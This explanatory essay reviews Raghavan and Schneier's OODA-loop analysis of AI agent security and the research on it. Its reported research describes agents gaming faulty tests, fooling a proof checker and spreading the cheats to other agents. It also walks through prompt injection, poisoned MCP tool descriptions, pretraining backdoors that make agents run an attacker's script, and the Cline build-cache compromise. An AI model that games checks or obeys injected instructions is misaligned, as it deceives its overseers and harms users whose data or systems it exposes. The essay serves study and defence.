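# Schneier and Raghavan on Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem

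## The essay and the decision loop it starts from

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), by Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, is a short essay on the security of AI agents, which are language models that call software tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The authors describe such an agent with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act, then repeat), a model of decision-making under opposition that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed in the 1970s. They argue that an agent has to take in material from strangers to be useful, and that hostile strangers can use this material to corrupt all four stages. In their view, an agent would still have this problem if it were faster or never misread its inputs. They conclude that designers will have to build agents around integrity, the assurance that data and processing are correct and that nobody has altered them without authorisation.

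*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* is a three-page essay by Raghavan and Schneier for "In Focus", a column in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*. Raghavan is a professor of computer science at the University of Southern California and an engineer at Fastly, a company that delivers web content. Schneier, who has written about computer security for decades, lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School and is chief security technology officer at the software company Inrupt. He posted the essay on his blog on 20 October 2025, and the bibliographic database Researchr lists it in the magazine's November–December 2025 issue (volume 23, issue 6, pages 80–82). The essay has four references and no experiments, so its claims about agents need evidence that other people have gathered.

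### Boyd's loop

Boyd (1927–1997) published almost nothing. He taught through briefings, one of which eventually took fourteen hours over two days. The fullest record of them is *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), a set of his slides that Air University Press issued from an August 1987 version.

In the loop's four stages, someone in a contest gathers information, interprets it, chooses a course of action and carries it out. The action changes the situation, so the next pass starts with new observations. Boyd called the second stage, orientation, "the most important part of the OODA loop" because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. By orientation he meant the images and impressions of the world that a person brings to events, which he traced to genetic heritage, cultural tradition, previous experience and unfolding circumstances. Two pilots who see the same glint in the sky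 may interpret it differently and then look in different places.

Boyd changed his diagram of the loop late in life. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on a website about his ideas, he was still describing a plain sequence of four steps in 1989. He concluded that the simple circle was inadequate in the early 1990s, while preparing his last briefing, *The Essence of Winning and Losing*, and drew many sketches before settling on a more complex diagram. Raghavan and Schneier use the simple version, as nearly everyone does.

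Boyd's best-known advice was to get inside an opponent's loop. In his slides, he recommends a faster tempo because quick, irregular moves make a fighter look ambiguous, and the opponent can then no longer form a mental picture that matches what is happening. This mismatch harms the opponent, and speed is one way to produce it. On a later slide, Boyd recommends getting inside the loop by being more subtle, indistinct and irregular, as well as quicker. Most readers, however, have taken the advice to be about speed. The military historian Michael Hankins (2018), in a short profile of Boyd, summarises the theory as both sides going round the loop, with the faster side winning.

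*Speed versus Quickness*, a post on the same website, gives an example that distinguishes the two readings. Side B can run through the four steps faster, but side A can monitor B's orientation while B cannot monitor A's. A therefore controls the pace of events and holds the initiative. According to the post, Boyd would have said that A had the quicker loop.

The combat evidence that the faster OODA loop wins is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Boyd's main example was the Korean War, in which American F-86 fighters supposedly shot down ten MiG-15s for every aircraft they lost, although the two types were roughly equal on paper. He credited the F-86's bubble canopy, which let pilots see more, and its hydraulic controls, which let them change manoeuvre sooner. In *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, Stephen Robinson found much lower ratios in later histories, with estimates ranging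 from 5.8 to one down to between 1.1 and 1.5 to one. He adds that American pilots caught many MiGs during take-off or landing, when the two sides were not competing to decide faster. Robinson had repeated the ten-to-one figure in a book on Boyd, and he thanks Hankins for correcting him. This doesn't weaken Raghavan and Schneier's argument, which gives speed no credit, but it is a reason not to treat the loop's record in war as support for their essay.

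### An agent books a trip

For example, a user might tell an agent to search their inbox for an invitation to a conference in Lisbon, then book flights and a hotel for under 900 euros.

For this agent, observing means receiving text. It searches the mailbox through a tool call, a structured request that makes other software do something, and the mail program returns six messages. Those messages join the context, which is all the text the model has when it produces its next output: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and every earlier tool result. Orienting means interpreting the situation, such as working out which of two similar messages is the real invitation. That interpretation depends partly on the context and partly on training, which took place long before the errand and corresponds loosely to the heritage and experience on Boyd's list.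 Deciding is choosing a next step, such as comparing flights before hotels. Acting is another tool call, this time to an airline's site. The airline's reply becomes the next observation, and an errand like this may take thirty passes through the loop.

The loop does not fit a language model exactly, because the model has no separate parts for orienting and deciding. One computation turns the context into the next output, and an analyst distinguishes the two stages only afterwards. But Boyd's point that orientation shapes observation still applies well. The agent chooses its own searches, so misreading the second message can affect which pages it opens for the rest of the errand.

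Now suppose that one of the six messages comes from a stranger and contains a line telling any assistant handling the mailbox to forward the traveller's passport scan to an outside address. If the agent complies, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material a model reads so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. The software developer Simon Willison named this kind of attack in September 2022. Raghavan and Schneier adopt his point that better filtering will not fix it, because the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted data through one channel, with the same privilege. They suspect that today's language models may never be free of the problem.

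Security engineers usually sort their aims into confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), availability (the system works when someone needs it) and integrity. Forwarding the passport breached confidentiality, but the breach began with a failure of integrity, because somebody without authority changed what the agent was doing. If the stranger's line had instead replaced the hotel's bank details with the stranger's own, the attack would have violated only integrity, since no secret would have leaked and no server would have gone down.

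Raghavan and Schneier think the field has workable answers for the other two aims. Replication and decentralisation keep systems available through failures, and authenticated encryption keeps data confidential. They see the gap in integrity, which is also why they say that fixing hallucination, models' tendency to produce confident falsehoods, would not be enough. The agent in the example may have understood the stranger's message correctly.

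### The adversary inside the loop

Raghavan and Schneier then use Boyd's phrase in a different sense. They describe a pilot inside an opponent's loop as acting on current information while the opponent was still working through the previous pass. Someone who attacks an AI agent doesn't need to outpace it, because attackers write some of the web pages, emails and documents that the agent observes and so are literally inside its loop. The agent's owner has also let them in: "We want adversaries inside our loop because that's where the data are." An agent that ignored mail from strangers might never find the invitation, and one that stayed off the open web could not compare hotels.

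Speed loses its value under this description. Completing the cycle sooner helps a pilot because the opponent is left reacting to stale events, but it brings an agent to the planted text sooner and leaves less time for anyone to check each step before the next. Schneier and Raghavan even call speed itself a possible vulnerability.

They also call the advantage of reading the whole web "identical to the attack surface", the set of points where an attacker can reach a system. "Identical" seems too strong. An airline's booking system gives the agent useful data that few outsiders can write to, while an inbox accepts text from anyone who knows the address. Usefulness and exposure overlap heavily, but their balance varies by source, and a designer has some control over which sources an agent reads for each errand. It is hard to dispute the weaker claim that an agent with no exposure would be of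 little use for this kind of work.

### How far the analogy holds

The reversal depends on Raghavan and Schneier's doubtful claim that traditional OODA analysis assumes trusted inputs and outputs. Boyd's own analysis made no such assumption. In an early slide of *Patterns of Conflict*, his main briefing, he recommends operations that "cloud or distort" the adversary's observations. Another slide lists deception among the things a commander should create and exploit, and defines it as "an impression of events as they are not". Boyd also took Sun Tzu's advice to shape the enemy's perception of the world.

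Late in the same briefing, Boyd applies this to defence against an armoured attack. The defender should arrange positions so that enemy patrols and reconnaissance build up a picture of something such as a belt of strongpoints, and should then shift into a series of ambushes. The attacker is therefore already relying on observations supplied by an adversary. None of the essay's four references is to Boyd, and its claim better fits the engineers who borrowed the loop for robotics, or the builders of older AI systems, who could often count on trustworthy sensors and a closed workspace.

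They also draw a physical contrast, writing that radar returns "couldn't lie about physics" and that tampering with an observation required physical access. Yet they concede in the same passage that stealth and jamming were among the most successful attacks on such systems. Both fool radar, and a jammer transmits from a distance, without access to the radar set. (Hankins recounts that Boyd himself wanted the F-15's radar as small as possible, or removed.) A reader commenting under *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* on Schneier's blog went further, arguing that every sensor leaves a gap between a physical thing and its measurement, and that deception can always enter there.

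Pilots also could not choose to observe only friendly sources. The hostile aircraft was the most important thing in the sky, and an enemy pilot controlled what it did. People in combat have always depended on information that an enemy controls.

Some critics would drop the loop altogether. Hankins reports the complaint that it is very simplistic and offers little insight or practical application. He largely agreed in a 2021 book, arguing that the loop is vague enough for admirers and detractors to see what they want in it, and that it describes a kind of learning most people do every day. The complaint has some force here, because Raghavan and Schneier's core argument doesn't depend on Boyd. Agents read text from strangers and cannot reliably separate it from their instructions. The loop adds modestly to this argument by showing that the process repeats, so a corrupted action helps produce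 the next observation, and by giving defenders four places to look for problems. It doesn't help predict which attacks will succeed or how often.

Boyd's emphasis on orientation is more useful to Schneier and Raghavan than the phrase they chose to reverse. It also shows how prompt injection differs from deceiving a commander. Boyd's deceived commander has a false picture of the battlefield but still wants to win the battle, while an agent that follows an injected instruction may end up with a different task. Armies guard against forged orders with codes and passwords, which let the recipient check separately who is speaking, but text in a model's context has no such check built in.

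The contrast with pilots partly holds, because deceiving an agent takes less effort and leaves no physical evidence to check. To fake an armoured division, an army needs dummy vehicles, radio traffic and soldiers to keep up the pretence. An aircraft that feints left has really gone left, and has used fuel and given up its position to do so. A stranger can write a false notice about a hotel in a minute and leave it where thousands of agents will read it. The words have no heat, mass or position for a second instrument to measure, which is what Raghavan and Schneier mean by "semantic observations have no physics". Cryptographic signatures can replace some of the missing evidence, because a mail server can prove which domain sent a message. But a hotel's genuine confirmation may quote a guest's comment, and the hotel's signature will cover that comment too.

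## How an attacker can corrupt each stage of the loop

Raghavan and Schneier list three kinds of risk for each stage of the loop. They offer no evidence for the lists, but other researchers have tested at least one item from each list.

### Observe: instructions nobody checked

The risks under Observe are adversarial examples, prompt injection and sensor spoofing. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misread it, such as a road sign with a sticker on it. Spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal. Raghavan and Schneier trace all three risks to an agent's inability to authenticate its observations or confirm that nobody has tampered with them.

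A study from August 2026 shows that some agents do little checking. Many companies now publish a file called llms.txt, which describes a website or software product for AI agents and often includes installation instructions. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that researchers at an Israeli start-up scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 of these files. Of these, 120 files, each on a different site, pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered.

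The researchers registered a handful of the names and put packages there that contacted their server when a machine ran them. A machine at a Fortune 500 company did so within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, and these included the coding agents Claude, Codex and Hermes. Schneier predicted that criminals would exploit the weakness. At least one already had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, which identifies the start-up as Pandex and reports that its researchers found real malware under one of the names. (It also gives somewhat different counts: 8,565 files and 237 bad references.)

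The instructions in these files were genuine and came from the company's own site rather than from an attacker, which makes this case different from prompt injection. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* attributes the dead references to typing errors, abandoned or renamed packages, and documentation that an AI model had made up. The case is in one way harder to defend against, because a digital signature on the file would have been valid. The agent needed to check who owned the name that each reference pointed to. The study gives no success rate because the researchers could not count the agents that read a file and installed nothing.

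### Orient: poisoned training data

A model's orientation comes partly from its training, so an attacker can influence it months before anyone deploys an agent. Schneier and Raghavan list three attacks on this stage: data poisoning (planting material in the training data), context manipulation and semantic backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and in a semantic backdoor the trigger is usually a topic or meaning instead of an exact string.

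Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker can poison a model with a roughly fixed number of documents, regardless of how much training data it has. Earlier research assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random word fragments. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger while writing normally without it. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

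Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using a backdoor more dangerous than gibberish, a command to download and run a script from the attacker's server. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data for models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands into a computer.

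One trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could easily appear in a user's own request. On 92.7% of test prompts with such a path, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string in material the agent read, such as a log. Poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer would not have detected the poisoning from those tests.

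These two studies do not show that 250 web pages can take over an agent. The 0.1% in Hu and colleagues' main experiment amounted to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues did not test the file-path trigger with so few documents.

An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds of doing this through comments on public web pages. They detected comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a large web crawl. In their simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of those pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying these rates gives about a 0.13% chance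 of success per page. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting. Planting 500,000 would take nearly 400 million pages.

The effect of poisoned training data may fade with later training. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one brand over another. After instruction training on clean data, their two largest models kept less than 15% of the effect, while smaller models kept more. Hu and colleagues found the reverse, a backdoor that was stronger in larger models, so whether the poisoning survives probably depends on what the attacker plants.

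### Decide: failures that need no attacker

For the Decide stage, Schneier and Raghavan list fine-tuning attacks, reward hacking and misaligned objectives. In a fine-tuning attack, someone tampers with the smaller dataset that shapes a model's behaviour after its main training. One experiment in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) poisoned 90 of the 4,500 training examples of refusing harmful requests. The attack then succeeded on more than 90% of prompts that contained the trigger.

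The other two items, reward hacking and misaligned objectives, can occur without an adversary. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, which a model may learn to do in ordinary training. A model has a misaligned objective when it pursues something its developers did not intend. Raghavan and Schneier mix attacks with these other failures, and the difference matters to a defender because keeping hostile text away from an agent does not correct behavior it learned during its developer's training.

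Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that such a habit can spread between agents. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and told them not to cheat to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In other trials, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

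Rejecting the cheats had a limited effect. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Results varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat.

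Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and an attacker with access to a team's shared record could do the same. But cheating could also start without a planted example. In one experiment, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

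### Act: poisoned tool descriptions

Raghavan and Schneier list output manipulation, tool confusion and action hijacking under the Act stage. They are particularly worried about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data sources. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends the names and ordinary-language descriptions of its tools, which go into the agent's context. Whoever runs the server can therefore add text to that context before the user has asked for anything.

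In tool poisoning, an attacker writes a tool description that adds a false rule about another, legitimate tool. The rule might change the recipient of every outgoing email. When the user asks the agent to send a message, the agent calls the real email tool with the attacker's address. The poisoned tool never runs, so the agent uses only trusted software.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, built 1,348 such tests around 353 tools from 45 real servers. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, and 72.8% of the time against the most vulnerable model, OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model refused fewer than 3% of the attacks. Those models are now old. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) reports tests from July 2026 on 18 models, including GPT-5.5, in twelve frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools). Success rates ranged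 from 4.6% to 24.1% across six of the frameworks with almost the same models and tool definitions, so the software around a model seems to matter a lot.

The two sets of tests are too different to show whether models have improved. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by testing older and newer models against the same attacks. Three of the five attacks that relied on misleading descriptions succeeded less often on the newer models, by 13 to 18 percentage points. One worked as often as before, and one had never worked. Attacks that needed only the presence of a malicious tool still succeeded at least 94% of the time.

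Poisoned descriptions appear to have been rare outside the laboratory in 2025. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports a scan of four public registries with about 31,000 listed tools. The scan found suspicious descriptions on six servers in one registry, and on two, nine and one in the others. Five of these servers seem to have had merely careless descriptions, which told agents to use other tools by name. Such instructions can lead an agent to call the wrong tool, a problem the essay lists as tool confusion.

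Tool poisoning fits awkwardly under Act because the agent first reads the tool's description as an observation. The false rule in the description then changes how the agent interprets the user's request, and the harm appears only when the agent acts. Raghavan and Schneier partly allow for this when they write that each tool call implicitly trusts the stages before it.

### Why one compromise can spread

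Raghavan and Schneier give four structural reasons why these risks are hard to contain. One is that a single poisoned piece of training data can affect millions of applications, because many products depend on the same few models. "Single" looks like an exaggeration, since 100 poisoned documents were too few in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but the argument holds as long as the number is small.

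They also point out that an attacker can poison a model's training data and exploit the result years later, since the compromise stays in the model. Hu and colleagues' backdoor would suit a patient attacker, because the model learns only a web address and the attacker can change the script there at any time. But developers replace their models often, and the poison would have to get into each new one.

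Agents also accumulate state, such as chat histories and key-value caches, which store intermediate calculations so that a model need not process the same text again. Hostile text from one pass can remain there for the next. This can be reconciled with Raghavan and Schneier's statement elsewhere that every inference "starts fresh". A deployed model's weights usually stay the same from one conversation to the next, so an earlier attack doesn't change the model, although its context may still contain the attacker's text.

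Their last reason is that agents compound the other problems. Each tool may run its own loop, and these loops nest and overlap. A model can check that a tool call has the right form, but it cannot verify what the tool will do. A tool described as querying a database might copy the whole database to a stranger.

Schneier and Raghavan similarly claim that each phase of training compounds earlier compromises. The evidence is mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, a later round of clean training on human preferences deactivated the backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the first round of clean post-training activated the backdoor by teaching the model the format for issuing commands, and later rounds barely weakened it.

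### From planted text to leaked keys

In the essay's main example, an attacker wants the secret keys that agents hold, which work like passwords between programs. The attacker plants coded instructions on web pages and waits for a developer to include them in a training set. Later, the attacker sends text that activates the hidden behaviour in an agent, which passes its keys to a server in a poorly regulated country. The compromise persists in chat histories and cached responses, and spreads to other agents.

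Researchers have demonstrated several of these steps separately, but none of these studies covers the whole sequence. Graf and colleagues simulated planting the text without posting anything on live websites. Hu and colleagues showed that planted text can survive clean post-training and that a string in something the agent reads can activate it, although this worked on only about a tenth of prompts. Their agent issued a command that would run the attacker's script, which could search for keys, but they did not test theft. In some tests, Wang and colleagues tried to make agents read a private key, but they used a poisoned tool description and no poisoned training data.

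Most attackers would not need to poison the training data, because someone who can put text in front of an agent can try an ordinary prompt injection immediately. Poisoning is worth the trouble mainly when injection alone fails, or when the trigger occurs naturally, as the file paths could in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

### The Cline compromise

In early 2026, an attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, began with text in the title of a problem report, or "issue". Anyone could file an issue, and Cline's developers used an AI model to sort them.

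The model observed the title along with the rest of the report. It failed to orient correctly when it interpreted the attacker's text as part of its own job. It then decided to follow the text's instructions and acted by running the attacker's code. The sorting job could not publish software itself, but it shared a build cache, which stores files so that later jobs run faster, with the job that built Cline's releases. The attacker's code altered the cache, the release job loaded the altered files, and the attacker was eventually able to publish an unauthorised release of Cline.

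The loop describes the first half of this incident well, although the boundary between orienting and deciding is unclear. The second half didn't need a language model, because it relied on an old weakness in software security in which a privileged job trusts files that a less privileged job can change. Raghavan and Schneier's point about accumulated state still applies, but the state here was a folder of build files, not the model's memory. A separate cache for releases would have blocked this route even if the attacker had fully controlled the model.

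### What memory keeps

Raghavan and Schneier argue that an agent's memory makes attacks hard to remove. If the agent summarises a poisoned conversation, "the summary includes the injection", and clearing the cache erases all the agent's context. They compare this with an attack that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. The attacker alters a compiler, the program that turns source code into working software, so that it secretly adds a flaw to other programs and to later versions of itself.

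A close parallel is an attack from July 2026 in which instructions in one Word document lead an AI assistant to copy them into another. The instructions can then outlast the conversation in which the assistant first read them. The evidence about summaries is weaker. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a model had written stray instructions into its own summary, which is the route the essay describes, but OpenAI observed no effect on the model's behaviour.

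Vaid's experiments give some idea of how much carries over. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem came with an empty record. Among agents whose record had been empty from the start, 32% cheated. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect had disappeared. Raghavan and Schneier's claim that systems with memory "can't forget attacks" is therefore too strong, at least for text that nobody has designed to survive a summary.

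Notes can do more damage when an agent records the trick itself. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found a way to fool the automatic checker while working on mathematical proofs. It saved the method in its memory as a breakthrough for future runs. The system also added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good technique found fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Clearing the first agent's memory at that point would have left the fraudulent proofs in the library.

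## Why language models confuse instructions with data, and whether that can be fixed

Raghavan and Schneier trace these attacks to the way language models process text. Their argument has four premises:

1. A model must reduce the world to symbols it can process, and attackers can exploit whatever the reduction loses.
2. All input reaches the model as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and no mechanism enforces different privileges for different tokens.
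3. Every proposed fix gives attackers a new route. They can forge the delimiters that mark off untrusted text, claim a high rank in a hierarchy of instructions, or attack a second model that developers add as a guard.
4. An AI system cannot verify its own integrity, because the verifier relies on the same corrupted machinery.

Schneier and Raghavan conclude that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs" (large language models). They compare it to autoimmune disorders in which the immune system mistakes healthy tissue for a pathogen that resembles it. They argue that because injected instructions resemble legitimate ones, a filter that rejects hostile prompts will also reject legitimate requests.

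The premise about lost information is the vaguest. Raghavan and Schneier give the example of a web address that looks suspicious to a person but is just valid syntax to a model. But people also miss warning signs. Willison describes an Anthropic test in which most of the paid developers approved a clearly dangerous command, while the company's automatic checker would have blocked most such commands. The argument depends more on the premise about privileges, which researchers can test by looking inside models.

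### Role tags and writing style

Developers do mark tokens, so the premise about privileges is wrong if read literally. Their software wraps each part of the context in role tags that label it as the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own reasoning or a tool's output. Someone who writes a web page cannot normally insert a real tag. Developers also train models to treat these roles differently, using tool output as information without obeying instructions in it. But the tags help only if they affect how the model processes the text.

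Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether it does. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell the roles apart. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the internal effect of the tags. They then applied it to real user messages relabelled as tool output. Across four models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probe still rated these messages 76% to 88% likely to be user text and at most 20% likely to be tool output, so writing style outweighed the label.

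To see whether this affects attacks, they added forged passages to harmful chat requests. Each passage imitated the model's own reasoning and gave a reason to comply. The attacks succeeded 61% of the time. When another model reworded the passages to keep the argument but remove the style of the target model's reasoning, the success rate fell to 10%. Absurd reasons worked about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

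Those figures are for users trying to get round a chatbot's refusals. To study strangers hijacking an agent, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make a model upload a secret file while it summarised a web page. They kept the injected command the same but varied the text around it. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated it most like user text. The surrounding text may also have made the command more persuasive in other ways, so this is weaker evidence about the cause than the rewording experiment.

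These experiments support a narrower version of the premise. Developers can label tokens, but the models tested did not reliably distinguish those labels from cues an attacker can imitate.

### Building the separation into the model

StruQ and SecAlign, two academic defences, keep the usual model design but fine-tune the model on examples that contain injected instructions, so that it learns to ignore them. Both have done poorly against attacks designed to beat them. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) used access to the models' weights to reach attack success rates of up to 70%. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke StruQ in every case they tried. Their attacks succeeded 96% of the time against a later version of SecAlign, compared with 2% for a fixed list of attacks.

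Other researchers have changed the model itself so that each token is marked with its origin. A language model begins by converting every token into a list of numbers. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotated this list by 90 degrees when the token came from data, so "send" in an email entered the model in a different form from "send" in the user's request. The attacks' average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another, without any training on attacks. These tests used single exchanges with small models. When a later group adapted ASIDE to an agent, the model could no longer call tools properly.

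*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) modifies attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens as it computes the next one. A model contains many attention heads, each with its own weighting. The researchers gave every head learned gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply its weights on trusted and untrusted tokens before the head rescales them to add up to 1. If a head initially gives equal weight to the user's instruction and one on an untrusted web page, gates of 1 and 0.1 reduce the web page's share from half to about 9%. Because the gates differ from head to head, some heads can give untrusted text very little weight while others still use it, so the model can summarise a web page without following its instructions.

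Shilov and colleagues tested the gates with attacking models that learned by trial and error. The best attacker succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B 97% of the time without a defence, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with the gates. For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%. Part of the improvement may reflect a weakness in the attack. The attacker that trained against the gated GPT-OSS model succeeded on only 3.2% of its practice attempts, so it had little to learn from.

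Attackers with access to the weights did better. They needed about three times as much computation to succeed in half the cases, but that still took only a few minutes on one modern AI chip. The gates also made the model worse at some tasks when nobody was attacking it. On one of four agent benchmarks, the gated Llama completed 18.3% of its tasks, compared with 33.7% for the ordinary model.

*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) reports a larger improvement from another design that marks each token's origin. The success rates of two attacks that use the model's weights fell from about 50% to about 1%. But both attacks came from earlier research, and a determined attacker would design a new one to beat this defence.

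Raghavan and Schneier ask whether the architecture of AI systems permits integrity at all. These designs suggest that the architecture can permit more integrity than it does now, and that developers can add some to an existing model. None comes with a guarantee. Shilov and colleagues point out that their gates do not determine which sources deserve trust, and that some jobs require an agent to follow outside instructions, such as the steps for installing a software package. The coding agents that installed unknown packages from llms.txt files were doing this kind of job.

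### Attackers who adapt

Most tests of defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' attempts to get round a model's own rules) used a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wanted to show that these tests were too easy. In October 2025 they tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to each defence. The attacks beat most of the defences over 90% of the time, although the original tests of most had found success rates near zero.

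This supports the premise that each fix opens a new route for attack, at least for the fixes available then. One defence marked trusted text with delimiters, and another repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Three of four separate detector models failed over 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. On a subset of the tests, participants in an online contest collectively broke every scenario, while an automated search broke 69%.

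The leading models have since become much harder to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest with 41 scenarios, which its organisers designed with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. By autumn 2026, attacks from that contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But testers replayed these attacks without adapting them to the newer models.

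In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much adaptation strengthens prompt injection attacks, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses tools for one job, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it use an unrelated tool, such as one that records blood pressure. Sixteen attacking agents worked on each scenario in eight teams of two. Together they could try up to 320 versions of the injected text, see how close each had come to succeeding and share notes. An attack counted only if the target called the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended details. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model resisted attackers running on Gemini 4 Argon.

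| Model under attack | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted all 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The results depended heavily on the attacker. When the attacking agents ran on any of the three Flash models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 queries in all 100 scenarios. Attackers also did better when they could learn from one scenario to the next. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, agents that started with no known strategies and kept no record of successes failed to break 35% of scenarios within 150 queries, compared with 5% for agents that could add each successful strategy to a shared list. A robustness score may therefore be out of date as soon as a better attacking model appears.

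These results don't show that a third of hostile emails would succeed against Gemini 4 Argon. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to measure whether a model follows injected instructions, apart from whether it recognises danger. Gemini 4 Argon might have refused a harmful version of the same request. They also switched off Google's safety classifiers and the defences that normally surround its models. In a smaller test on Gemini 3.6 Flash, with those defences on, a weaker attacker and a limit of 25 queries, attacks succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios. A real attacker might also be unable to try hundreds of versions on a victim's agent, but could rehearse on another copy of the same model.

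In Anthropic's own tests, the attack success rate depended on the kind of work. According to VentureBeat, the company's February 2026 figures show that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The Decoder reported that Anthropic found no successful attacks on the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

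Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quoted the company's July results on a broader benchmark. Attackers succeeded in 0.2% of single attempts against Opus 5 and 2.0% of the time when allowed up to 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

### How small rates add up

Even a very low attack success rate can be too high for an agent that reads a lot of hostile text. If each hostile text has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* texts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.1% and *n* is 1,000, that chance is about 63%. To keep it below 1% for the same 1,000 texts, a developer would have to reduce *p* to about 0.001%.

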